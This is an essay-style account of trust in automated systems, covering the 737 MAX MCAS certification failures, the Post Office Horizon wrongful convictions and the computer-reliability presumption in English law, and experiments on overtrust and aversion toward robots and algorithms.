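A better log entry might have saved the pilots, but their manual still would not have explained MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 had asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing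 system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

The committee also reports Boeing's defence that its employees repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS and described it as new. The documents partly support this. For example, a 2014 presentation to Southwest had two slides on MCAS. But the airline's pilots say they learned of the system only after the Lion Air crash.

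Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, also described an alert that would warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAXs. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after Flight 610 had crashed. A pilot who had read the manual carefully would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the sensors agreed.

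Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in their report.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again activated MCAS, this time repeatedly, with four activations. Pilots knew more about the software by then because Boeing had described it to airlines the previous November, and regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unexpected stabilizer movement. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out that regulators had not required formal training.

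Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) found that MCAS had contributed. France's accident investigators, the BEA (2023), accepted this but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. The American investigators, the NTSB (2022), argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and took the unusual step of publishing their comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. They also concluded that the sensor had most likely hit a bird.

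The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible, since a Lion Air crew had managed it the day before Flight 610. But that crew had an extra pilot to diagnose the problem, while Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary two-pilot crews recovering quickly.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a false activation as they would to a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the motor keeps moving the stabilizer in one direction. FAA guidance presumed pilots could recognize and counter this failure within four seconds. The international panel of regulators that later reviewed the certification found no studies to support this guidance.

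In Boeing's simulator tests in 2012, one test pilot dealt with the failure in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shown any of them to the FAA, which did not require Boeing to share them.

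Even the four-second result was probably optimistic. A failed sensor also set off warnings about airspeed and altitude and made the control column shake. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced this combination, so they did not measure how long pilots would take to find the right procedure among several that seemed to apply.

Pilots' reaction time helped determine how many sensors MCAS needed. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated a false activation one level lower, as "hazardous", because it expected trained pilots to catch it, and at that level its assessment did not require a second sensor. After the 2012 tests, an engineer had asked whether pilots' training and knowledge of the system would let them react quickly enough to justify the lower rating. Boeing kept that rating but later removed the information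 about MCAS from the manual.

### A certificate for a weaker system

The original MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

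Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. It had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than one. But in a simulator, Indonesia's investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

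The FAA might have caught this, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under a long-standing arrangement, the FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It at first kept responsibility for approving the safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated that too in the last months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

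These employees have a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any had told the FAA. One had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but colleagues did not act on the concern and no one raised it outside Boeing.

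Delegation may be only partly to blame. The international panel found that Boeing had given separate groups at the FAA fragments of information about MCAS, and had not updated some of the certification documents after the redesign. FAA engineers working from those documents could have approved the same system. Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS would now work at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it do so on test flights. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found no rule violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS. If that is correct, an aircraft could comply with every rule and still have a fault like this one.

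Boeing unintentionally came close to running Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust follows a change in a system's quality. It made MCAS more powerful, and more dangerous when a sensor failed, but nothing that airlines, pilots or passengers relied on changed in response. The record of older 737s could not reflect the change, because those aircraft did not have MCAS. The certificate could have reflected it only if someone had repeated the analysis behind it. Passengers were reasonable to trust the FAA, which had usually been right, but in this case their trust did not depend on whether MCAS was safe.

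### Three days in March 2019

The second crash forced regulators to decide how much to trust the aircraft before investigators had read the flight recorders. China grounded the MAX the next day, noting that both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft of the same model and happened soon after take-off. Britain grounded the MAX as a precaution on 12 March because regulators there did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The European Union's regulator followed that day, reasoning that the two accidents might have similar causes. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite tracking data suggested that the Ethiopian flight had followed a similar path to the Lion Air one.

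The FAA told other countries on 11 March that it had no data to draw conclusions from. The next evening its acting head said a review of the MAX's "aggregate safety performance" showed no systemic problems and gave no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data pointed to a link between the crashes.

Until then the regulators had much the same evidence about the second crash and differed mainly over what to do while it was incomplete. Britain stopped MAX flights because it lacked the recorder data, while the FAA let them continue for the same reason. The FAA's approach makes sense for an aircraft with decades of safe flights, because a single crash is then weak evidence about the design, but the MAX had been flying for less than two years and had already had two similar crashes.

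The FAA also had evidence that was unavailable to passengers. In December 2018 its own analysts had estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. If that lifetime were thirty years, there would be one crash every two years. That was a very high risk from one fault in one model, since the world's airlines together have recently averaged about six fatal accidents a year. The FAA may have thought the risk acceptable for the few months that Boeing needed to change the software, especially once pilots had written instructions. The committee found that the FAA's head of aviation safety was not familiar with the details of the estimate even a year later.

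### What the law has changed

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with the redesigned MCAS and mandatory simulator training for pilots. The next month Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The law also gives the FAA more say over which of a manufacturer's employees may act on the agency's behalf, but it did not end such delegation. In 2019 the FAA had taken over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX, and in September 2025 it gave part of that job back to Boeing.

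The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over MCAS. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the case, and the judge dismissed it in November 2025. A jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only individual charged, in 2022.

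### Whether passengers avoided the MAX

Few passengers know what model of aircraft they are on, but the crashes made the MAX famous. During the grounding, many people told pollsters they would be reluctant to fly on one. In March 2019, the travel site Kayak added a filter that let customers exclude the MAX from their searches. People could therefore tell the MAX from other aircraft, at least when somebody drew their attention to it.

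It is harder to say how many of them actually avoided the MAX. It returned to American service in the middle of the pandemic, when few people were flying, so simply comparing bookings from before and after the grounding would be little help. Airlines can also swap aircraft after a customer has booked, and some call the model a "737-8". But airlines kept ordering the MAX and put it on ordinary routes, which they would have been slow to do if many customers were refusing to board. Many of those who had said they would avoid it probably flew on it later, because the fare was good, their worry had faded or they didn't notice. A full aircraft is weak evidence that its passengers trust it, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance implies.

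In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Use of Kayak's aircraft filter rose sharply, although the people who used it may not have changed their bookings. In an AP-NORC poll shortly afterwards, 71% called flying safe, but the question was about flying in general, so they may still have worried about the MAX.

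Avoiding the MAX was also a less precise precaution in 2024 than in early 2019. MCAS was specific to the MAX, so anyone who chose another model between the two crashes avoided a real and unusual danger. The panel blew out in 2024 because bolts were missing after work at Boeing's factory. The older 737-900ER has the same kind of panel, and the FAA urged airlines to inspect those too. Passengers who wanted to avoid the new hazard needed to know how well each aircraft had been built, which they could not learn from any booking site.

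## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions: a legal presumption that computers work

Most subpostmasters in Britain are self-employed shopkeepers who run a local post office under contract. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system from the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu. Unlike airline passengers, who could avoid the 737 MAX with some effort, they had no alternative. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible.

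Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025). The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the figure at over 700. That is close to the number the Post Office prosecuted itself, using the right of anyone in England and Wales to bring a private prosecution. The higher figure includes other prosecutors' cases.

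### How a branch could lose money that never existed

Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, weekly at first and later monthly, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Theft can cause a shortfall, as can a clerk handing over £20 instead of £10, or a software fault that raises Horizon's figure.

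In October 2015, a subpostmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash at a small outreach branch. The screen did not clear when it should have, so she pressed Enter again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, as £32,000 in total, which made the branch appear to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 repeated deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. Staff at headquarters had already corrected most of them, but each correction depended on someone there noticing the error.

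An older fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, sometimes stopped the computers on a branch's counters from sharing records. A clerk could then accept a transfer of cash at one counter, see no sign of it at the next and accept it again. Another fault made discrepancies reappear in the accounts of 14 branches a year later. In cases like these, the subpostmaster might see nothing unusual except a total that did not match the cash.

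### From a shortfall to a conviction

The Post Office treated shortfalls as debts that subpostmasters owed. Those who could not explain a shortfall often paid it from their savings. Others could not pay, so they declared cash they did not have in order to close the accounts and open the next morning. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if no money was missing. Many pleaded guilty to this charge because the Post Office would then drop a charge of theft, so no jury considered whether Horizon was right in their cases.

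Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did go to trial, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing nearly £75,000. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters as an MP, later reminded the House of Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison, on her son's tenth birthday.

The rise in convictions, from an average of about eight a year before 1999 to more than fifty, was a warning. PLC Magazine counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use in 1996. The Post Office could have looked for the allegedly stolen money to test whether computer accounts were exposing thefts that paper ones had hidden. Its investigators often failed to show where any of the money had gone and relied on Horizon's figure anyway, which looks like automation bias.

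### Section 69 and its repeal

Courts had previously required evidence that computer records were reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party using a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Otherwise, the statement was inadmissible.

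In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the accused shows that the computer may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

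The Post Office had argued for repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it, according to the Solicitors Journal. The commission had some good reasons for recommending repeal. Computers were already everywhere, and proving that each one worked was becoming a burden even where nobody doubted it. But the commission also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or caused by what the operator typed in. The barrister Paul Marshall has called the commission's mistake "colossal". A crashed till is obvious, but a false delivery of £24,000 looks just like a real one in the accounts.

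The presumption also applies equally to reliable and unreliable systems, so in Lee and See's terms, the trust of a court that follows it has no resolution, at least until somebody produces evidence about the particular computer. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the court's trust is unwarranted even when the computer works, because Horizon could have become twice as faulty without changing how courts treated its figures.

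### Evidence that only the accuser could get

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle. Once the accused has met it, the prosecution must prove the computer's reliability to the criminal standard. But BCS, the professional body for computing, told the government in 2025 that rebutting the presumption was "exceptionally difficult", Computer Weekly reported.

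A subpostmaster using Horizon could see that the total was wrong but not how the software had reached it. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and records of the faults that branches had reported, but subpostmasters had no access to these. Many say that staff on the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having trouble. They could hardly ask for documents about a fault they didn't know existed, and if they asked for everything, a judge might refuse the request as too vague.

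Misra's lawyers did repeatedly ask for more, and her expert witness could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but lacked the records to show that it had. In the autumn of 2010, around the time of her trial, staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu were discussing a fault that had produced mismatched accounts at about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. The jury did not hear about the fault. As with TWA Flight 514, people inside the system knew of a hazard that was unknown to those exposed to it, but this time the people who knew had a reason to keep quiet.

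Getting enough of Fujitsu's records before a judge eventually took about 550 subpostmasters, suing together with outside funding. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The subpostmasters settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, most of which went to legal costs and the funders.

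### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

A system can be right nearly all the time and still produce more false shortfalls than there are thieves. If 14,000 branches each drew up accounts once a month, and 99.9% of those accounts were free of false shortfalls, 168 of the 168,000 accounts each year would wrongly show money missing. If one subpostmaster in 500 stole from the branch each year, and each theft showed up as one shortfall, there would be 28 thefts, which is more than three times the yearly number of convictions before 1999.

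There would then be 196 shortfalls from these two causes, and only one in seven would be a theft. If the true number of thefts were eight a year, only about one shortfall in 22 would be a theft. If an investigator reasoned that Horizon was 99.9% accurate, and that a subpostmaster with a shortfall was therefore 99.9% likely to be a thief, the investigator would be wrong most of the time.

| Accounts free of false shortfalls | False shortfalls a year | Thefts a year | Share of these shortfalls that are thefts |
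|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 168 | 28 | 14% |
| 99.99% | About 17 | 28 | 63% |
| 99.999% | About 2 | 28 | 94% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows Horizon's real error rate, and they leave out honest mistakes at the counter, which would further lower the share of shortfalls caused by theft. Over 16 years, a 99.9% accurate system would produce nearly 2,700 false shortfalls, and a third of those would be enough to account for all 900 convictions. Even if the system were ten times as accurate, investigators would need evidence beyond the shortfall itself, such as unexplained deposits in a subpostmaster's bank account, to tell who had stolen money.

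### The Post Office's statistical defence

The High Court considered a similar calculation in 2019. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, estimated the total effect of Horizon's faults and spread it over the roughly three million monthly accounts branches had produced. He concluded that a fault was very unlikely to have caused a significant shortfall in any one claimant's account in any one month.

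Mr Justice Fraser rejected this analysis because he thought it rested on too many assumptions and estimates, and that an average across the whole network could not settle what had happened in a particular branch. Using the average is also a problem because the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. They were suing over shortfalls they could not explain. In the 99.9% example, the chance that a given month's account contains a false shortfall is one in a thousand, but if a shortfall has appeared and is not an honest mistake, the chance that it is false is six in seven.

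Worden's argument would have been stronger if Horizon's faults had been extremely rare, as in the last row of the table. Whether they were that rare depended on how many faults there were and how much money they had affected, and Fujitsu's records gave incomplete information about both. Even so, Worden and the claimants' expert agreed that there was strong evidence that at least a dozen faults had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

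In his judgment of December 2019, Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". The version that replaced it in 2010 was slightly better but still had many faults, and only the version in use from 2017 was far more reliable. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The legal presumption that computers work stayed the same over these two decades, even though Horizon's reliability varied a great deal.

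### Clearing the convicted

The judgment gave convicted subpostmasters the evidence they had lacked. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and upheld three that it found had not depended on Horizon's figures. But appeals were slow, and by the start of 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. That January ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal. The drama revealed nothing new, as Computer Weekly notes, but the government acted quickly afterwards. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which became law on 24 May, quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland passed its own law.

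Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who really had stolen. Reviewing each case would have been more accurate, but many of the records had gone, and some of the convicted were dying before courts could hear their appeals. Clearing almost everyone was probably a better blanket policy than believing nearly every Horizon prosecution, as courts had done for years, but no blanket policy would have been needed if courts had examined the evidence at the time.

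A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that at least some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that Horizon's data was accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) had already linked the presumption to avoidable deaths. The police investigation was continuing in June 2026.

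### Whether disclosure was the real failure

Some people think the presumption gets too much of the blame. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might undermine their case or help the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed Fujitsu's records, subpostmasters could have used them to rebut the presumption. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributed the injustice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and warned that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court.

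Good evidence supports this view. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose that advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020. The Court of Appeal also based its 2021 decision on failures of investigation and disclosure, which it considered serious enough to make the prosecutions an affront to justice.

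Section 69 was also a weak safeguard. Someone responsible for the computer could satisfy it by signing a certificate, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. Fujitsu's employees kept signing statements in much the same words as section 69 long after Parliament had repealed it, so they could presumably have signed the same statements if it had still been law.

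Some of the convictions that campaigners blame on the presumption date from when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish told the Lords in February 2026 about a subpostmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter clearing her name. He blamed the presumption for her conviction, but the Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998. Cases involving Capture, an earlier and simpler accounting program that branches used in the 1990s, also date from that period. Fewer than 30 people are thought to have Capture convictions, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal, according to Westminster Brief.

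But disclosure and the presumption are hard to separate. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must look for its faults, and the defence can question whoever says there are none. If the law presumes that the system works, the prosecutor has less reason to look and may honestly have nothing to disclose. The Ministry of Justice conceded in the same press release that changing the presumption could leave defendants better equipped to challenge computer evidence. At most, the evidence shows that honest disclosure would have prevented many of the convictions under either rule, and that the presumption made dishonesty and lack of curiosity much easier to get away with.

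Disclosure is also becoming harder to do well. The government plans to modernize it because a single investigation can now involve millions of documents, and prosecutors are turning to AI to search them. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that an AI tool may find every document containing the word "fraud" and miss an innocuous email that would have helped the defence. In a case like Misra's, the crucial document might be an engineer's note about a different branch, and the defence would have to trust the AI tool to find it.

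### The attempt to change the rule

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. That line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor. *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (New Law Journal, 2025) reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure.

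By February 2026 the government had still not said what it would do. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. In the debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But she said criminal courts use computer evidence every day, including phone messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every such system worked.

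Baroness Kidron had pointed out earlier in the debate that ministers in the current and previous governments had given much the same reason for refusing to act. She argued that if almost every case involves computer evidence, testing that evidence is more important. Both of them have a point. A mistaken presumption does more harm the more often courts apply it, but so does a requirement that delays trials, and people may be held in prison while they wait.

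Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower amendment, whose text is in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*. It would have removed the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable. This answers most of the minister's objection, because few defendants would dispute that a text message arrived. It does less for somebody in Misra's position, who needs to know about a fault before a challenge will look reasonable. Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, and no version of the amendment settled this.

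Other countries' experience gives some reason to think that a stricter rule could work. Lord Arbuthnot summarized for the Lords a letter he had received from Levitt. In France, the party using digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. India requires a strict statutory process of authentication. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt".

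The comparison weakens the claim that any stricter rule would be unworkable, but it doesn't show that the stricter rules catch faulty software. A record can be unaltered and still be wrong, as Dalmellington's was. India's process shares one of section 69's weaknesses, a heavy reliance on certificates. Germany's testing requirement is closer to what Horizon needed, provided that somebody repeats the tests when the software changes. Boeing's redesign of MCAS shows that this doesn't happen automatically.

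Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, then discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish that a computer was working in every case that uses its output, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). Members approved a set of changes, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

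The changes are modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as rules to encourage compliance with conditions for admissibility that are already in statute. The statute, the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires among other things that if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, that information must be proved accurate. This could help where a clerk typed in the wrong amount, but not obviously where the software recorded a correct entry four times. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but he told the Lords that her approach left in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable.

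The committee signed its next set of rules on 12 June without the changes, and scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. Even if it adopts the changes, the presumption will remain unless an Act of Parliament or a senior court abolishes it.

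## Experiments in which people see a machine fail

The courts that convicted subpostmasters rarely saw evidence of Horizon's faults. Experimenters can let some volunteers see a machine make a mistake, hide the mistake from others, and compare how many in each group then rely on the machine. In some of these experiments, people avoid a machine after seeing it make a few mistakes, even though it is still their best option, while in others people follow a machine that misled them minutes before.

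### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known example of people following a machine that had failed them. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room without knowing the study's purpose. A hidden researcher steered the robot. In the main experiment, it took 13 people to the room efficiently, but led another 13 into the wrong room first and went round in circles.

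The volunteers then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

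All 26 followed the robot. The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, during the emergency it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in, though only six people faced this version, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three took the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), Wagner counted one fewer person leaving by the marked exit.

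The sample is small, but chance can't easily explain such a lopsided result. If only half of people would follow a robot that had just misled them, all 13 participants would follow it in about one in 8,000 experiments of this size. If 80% would, all 13 would follow it in about one in 18. So most students in that position would probably follow the robot, though a sizeable minority might refuse.

A more serious doubt is whether the volunteers thought they were in danger. They rated the scenario low for realism. Some explained the risk away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel threatened. Anyone who suspects that a university is running a test can reasonably assume that its robot will not lead them into a fire. Wagner reports that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, but almost everybody followed it, so the comparison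 could hardly have shown a difference.

It is also unclear whether the volunteers trusted the robot. Afterwards, 81% said that following it meant they had trusted it, but Wagner suspects they inferred this from what they had done. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, and someone who sees only one way out isn't choosing whether to trust the robot. People also go along with robots they find suspicious. Wagner describes an experiment in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

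Later work suggests that following an evacuation robot is common but not universal. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that about 95% of 112 people followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit after another unexpected smoke alarm. The study compared individuals with groups and one type of robot with another, so it adds little about the effect of an earlier failure. Wagner (2021) reports in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that only about 12% of evacuees followed a different team's robot in a simulated evacuation.

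### The same failure on a screen

The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot because online volunteers had done so. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked people to find their way out of two simulated office mazes and let them choose before each one whether to have a robot guide. The robot guided half of its users well and half badly. About half of the people reported less trust in it after one bad performance.

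People were more likely to stop using the robot after it failed when they had more to lose. In one version of the experiment, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In another, they had 30 seconds to escape a burning building or their character would die. After a single failure, the number choosing the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and by 50% in the emergency version. Some people in the bonus version said they no longer trusted the robot but used it again because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

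The team also built an online version of the office experiment, in which a robot got lost on the way to a meeting and then offered to lead the person out during an emergency. People trusted the robot much less after its mistake and were much less likely to follow it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested ways to win trust back in a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. The robot regained trust if it apologized or promised to do better when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it did so straight after the mistake.

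The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot in the real corridor became an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. This fits Wagner's account of real evacuations, where tense and confused people react to whatever guidance they get without considering how well the guide has performed. Surveys and simulations may therefore be poor predictors of what people will do when an alarm is ringing.

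### Algorithm aversion

Forecasting experiments give people plenty of time and an explicit choice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to use business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants saw the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made predictions themselves and learned how accurate they were, some did both and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in some studies it was another person.

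Human predictions of the students' success had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, humans had 90% to 97% more. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. In terms of the two-system example, seeing evidence of which forecaster was more reliable made people more likely to choose the less reliable one. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

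*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts partly overcame their reluctance to use it. When people had to accept the model's forecasts of students' test scores unchanged, about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about three quarters did, and they earned more as a result. In a further experiment, nearly as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten. People seemed to want some control over the forecasts but to care little about how much.

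Letting people adjust an algorithm's output slightly helps when the algorithm is good, because small adjustments can't do much damage. But the same option can be added to a bad algorithm and would presumably make it more popular too, so it raises trust without helping people tell good algorithms from bad ones.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and then gave a final answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. For the weight estimates, the average was 0.45 among participants who thought the advice came from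 an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from people.

The preference also appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and how attracted one person would be to another. It weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for their work gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

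### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters.

| Experiment | Did people see the machine err? | What else could they do? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged fire | Most did | Leave by a marked exit, which many did not notice | Nearly all followed the robot |
| Online maze, emergency version | Half of the robot's users did | Find their own way | The number choosing the robot halved after a failure |
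| Forecasting students' success | Some did | Rely on a human's forecasts | Those who saw the model's errors chose it less |
| Estimating weight from a photograph | No | Keep to their own first estimate | They gave an algorithm's advice more weight than people's |

Whether people have seen an algorithm make mistakes largely explains why some experiments find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation. Logg and colleagues' participants, who favored the algorithm, had no record of its mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts usually chose the model too. This explanation is the best supported because the 2015 experiments randomly assigned people to see the errors or not. It does not explain people's behavior in the fire, where most had seen the robot go wrong and recognized the mistake.

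Time pressure may explain some of that. In the maze, people decided whether to use the robot before the clock started, so they could think about its last performance, whereas in the corridor they decided with an alarm sounding. The alternative was also much less obvious in the corridor, where volunteers had to notice a sign behind a flashing robot. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between the human and the model, presented side by side.

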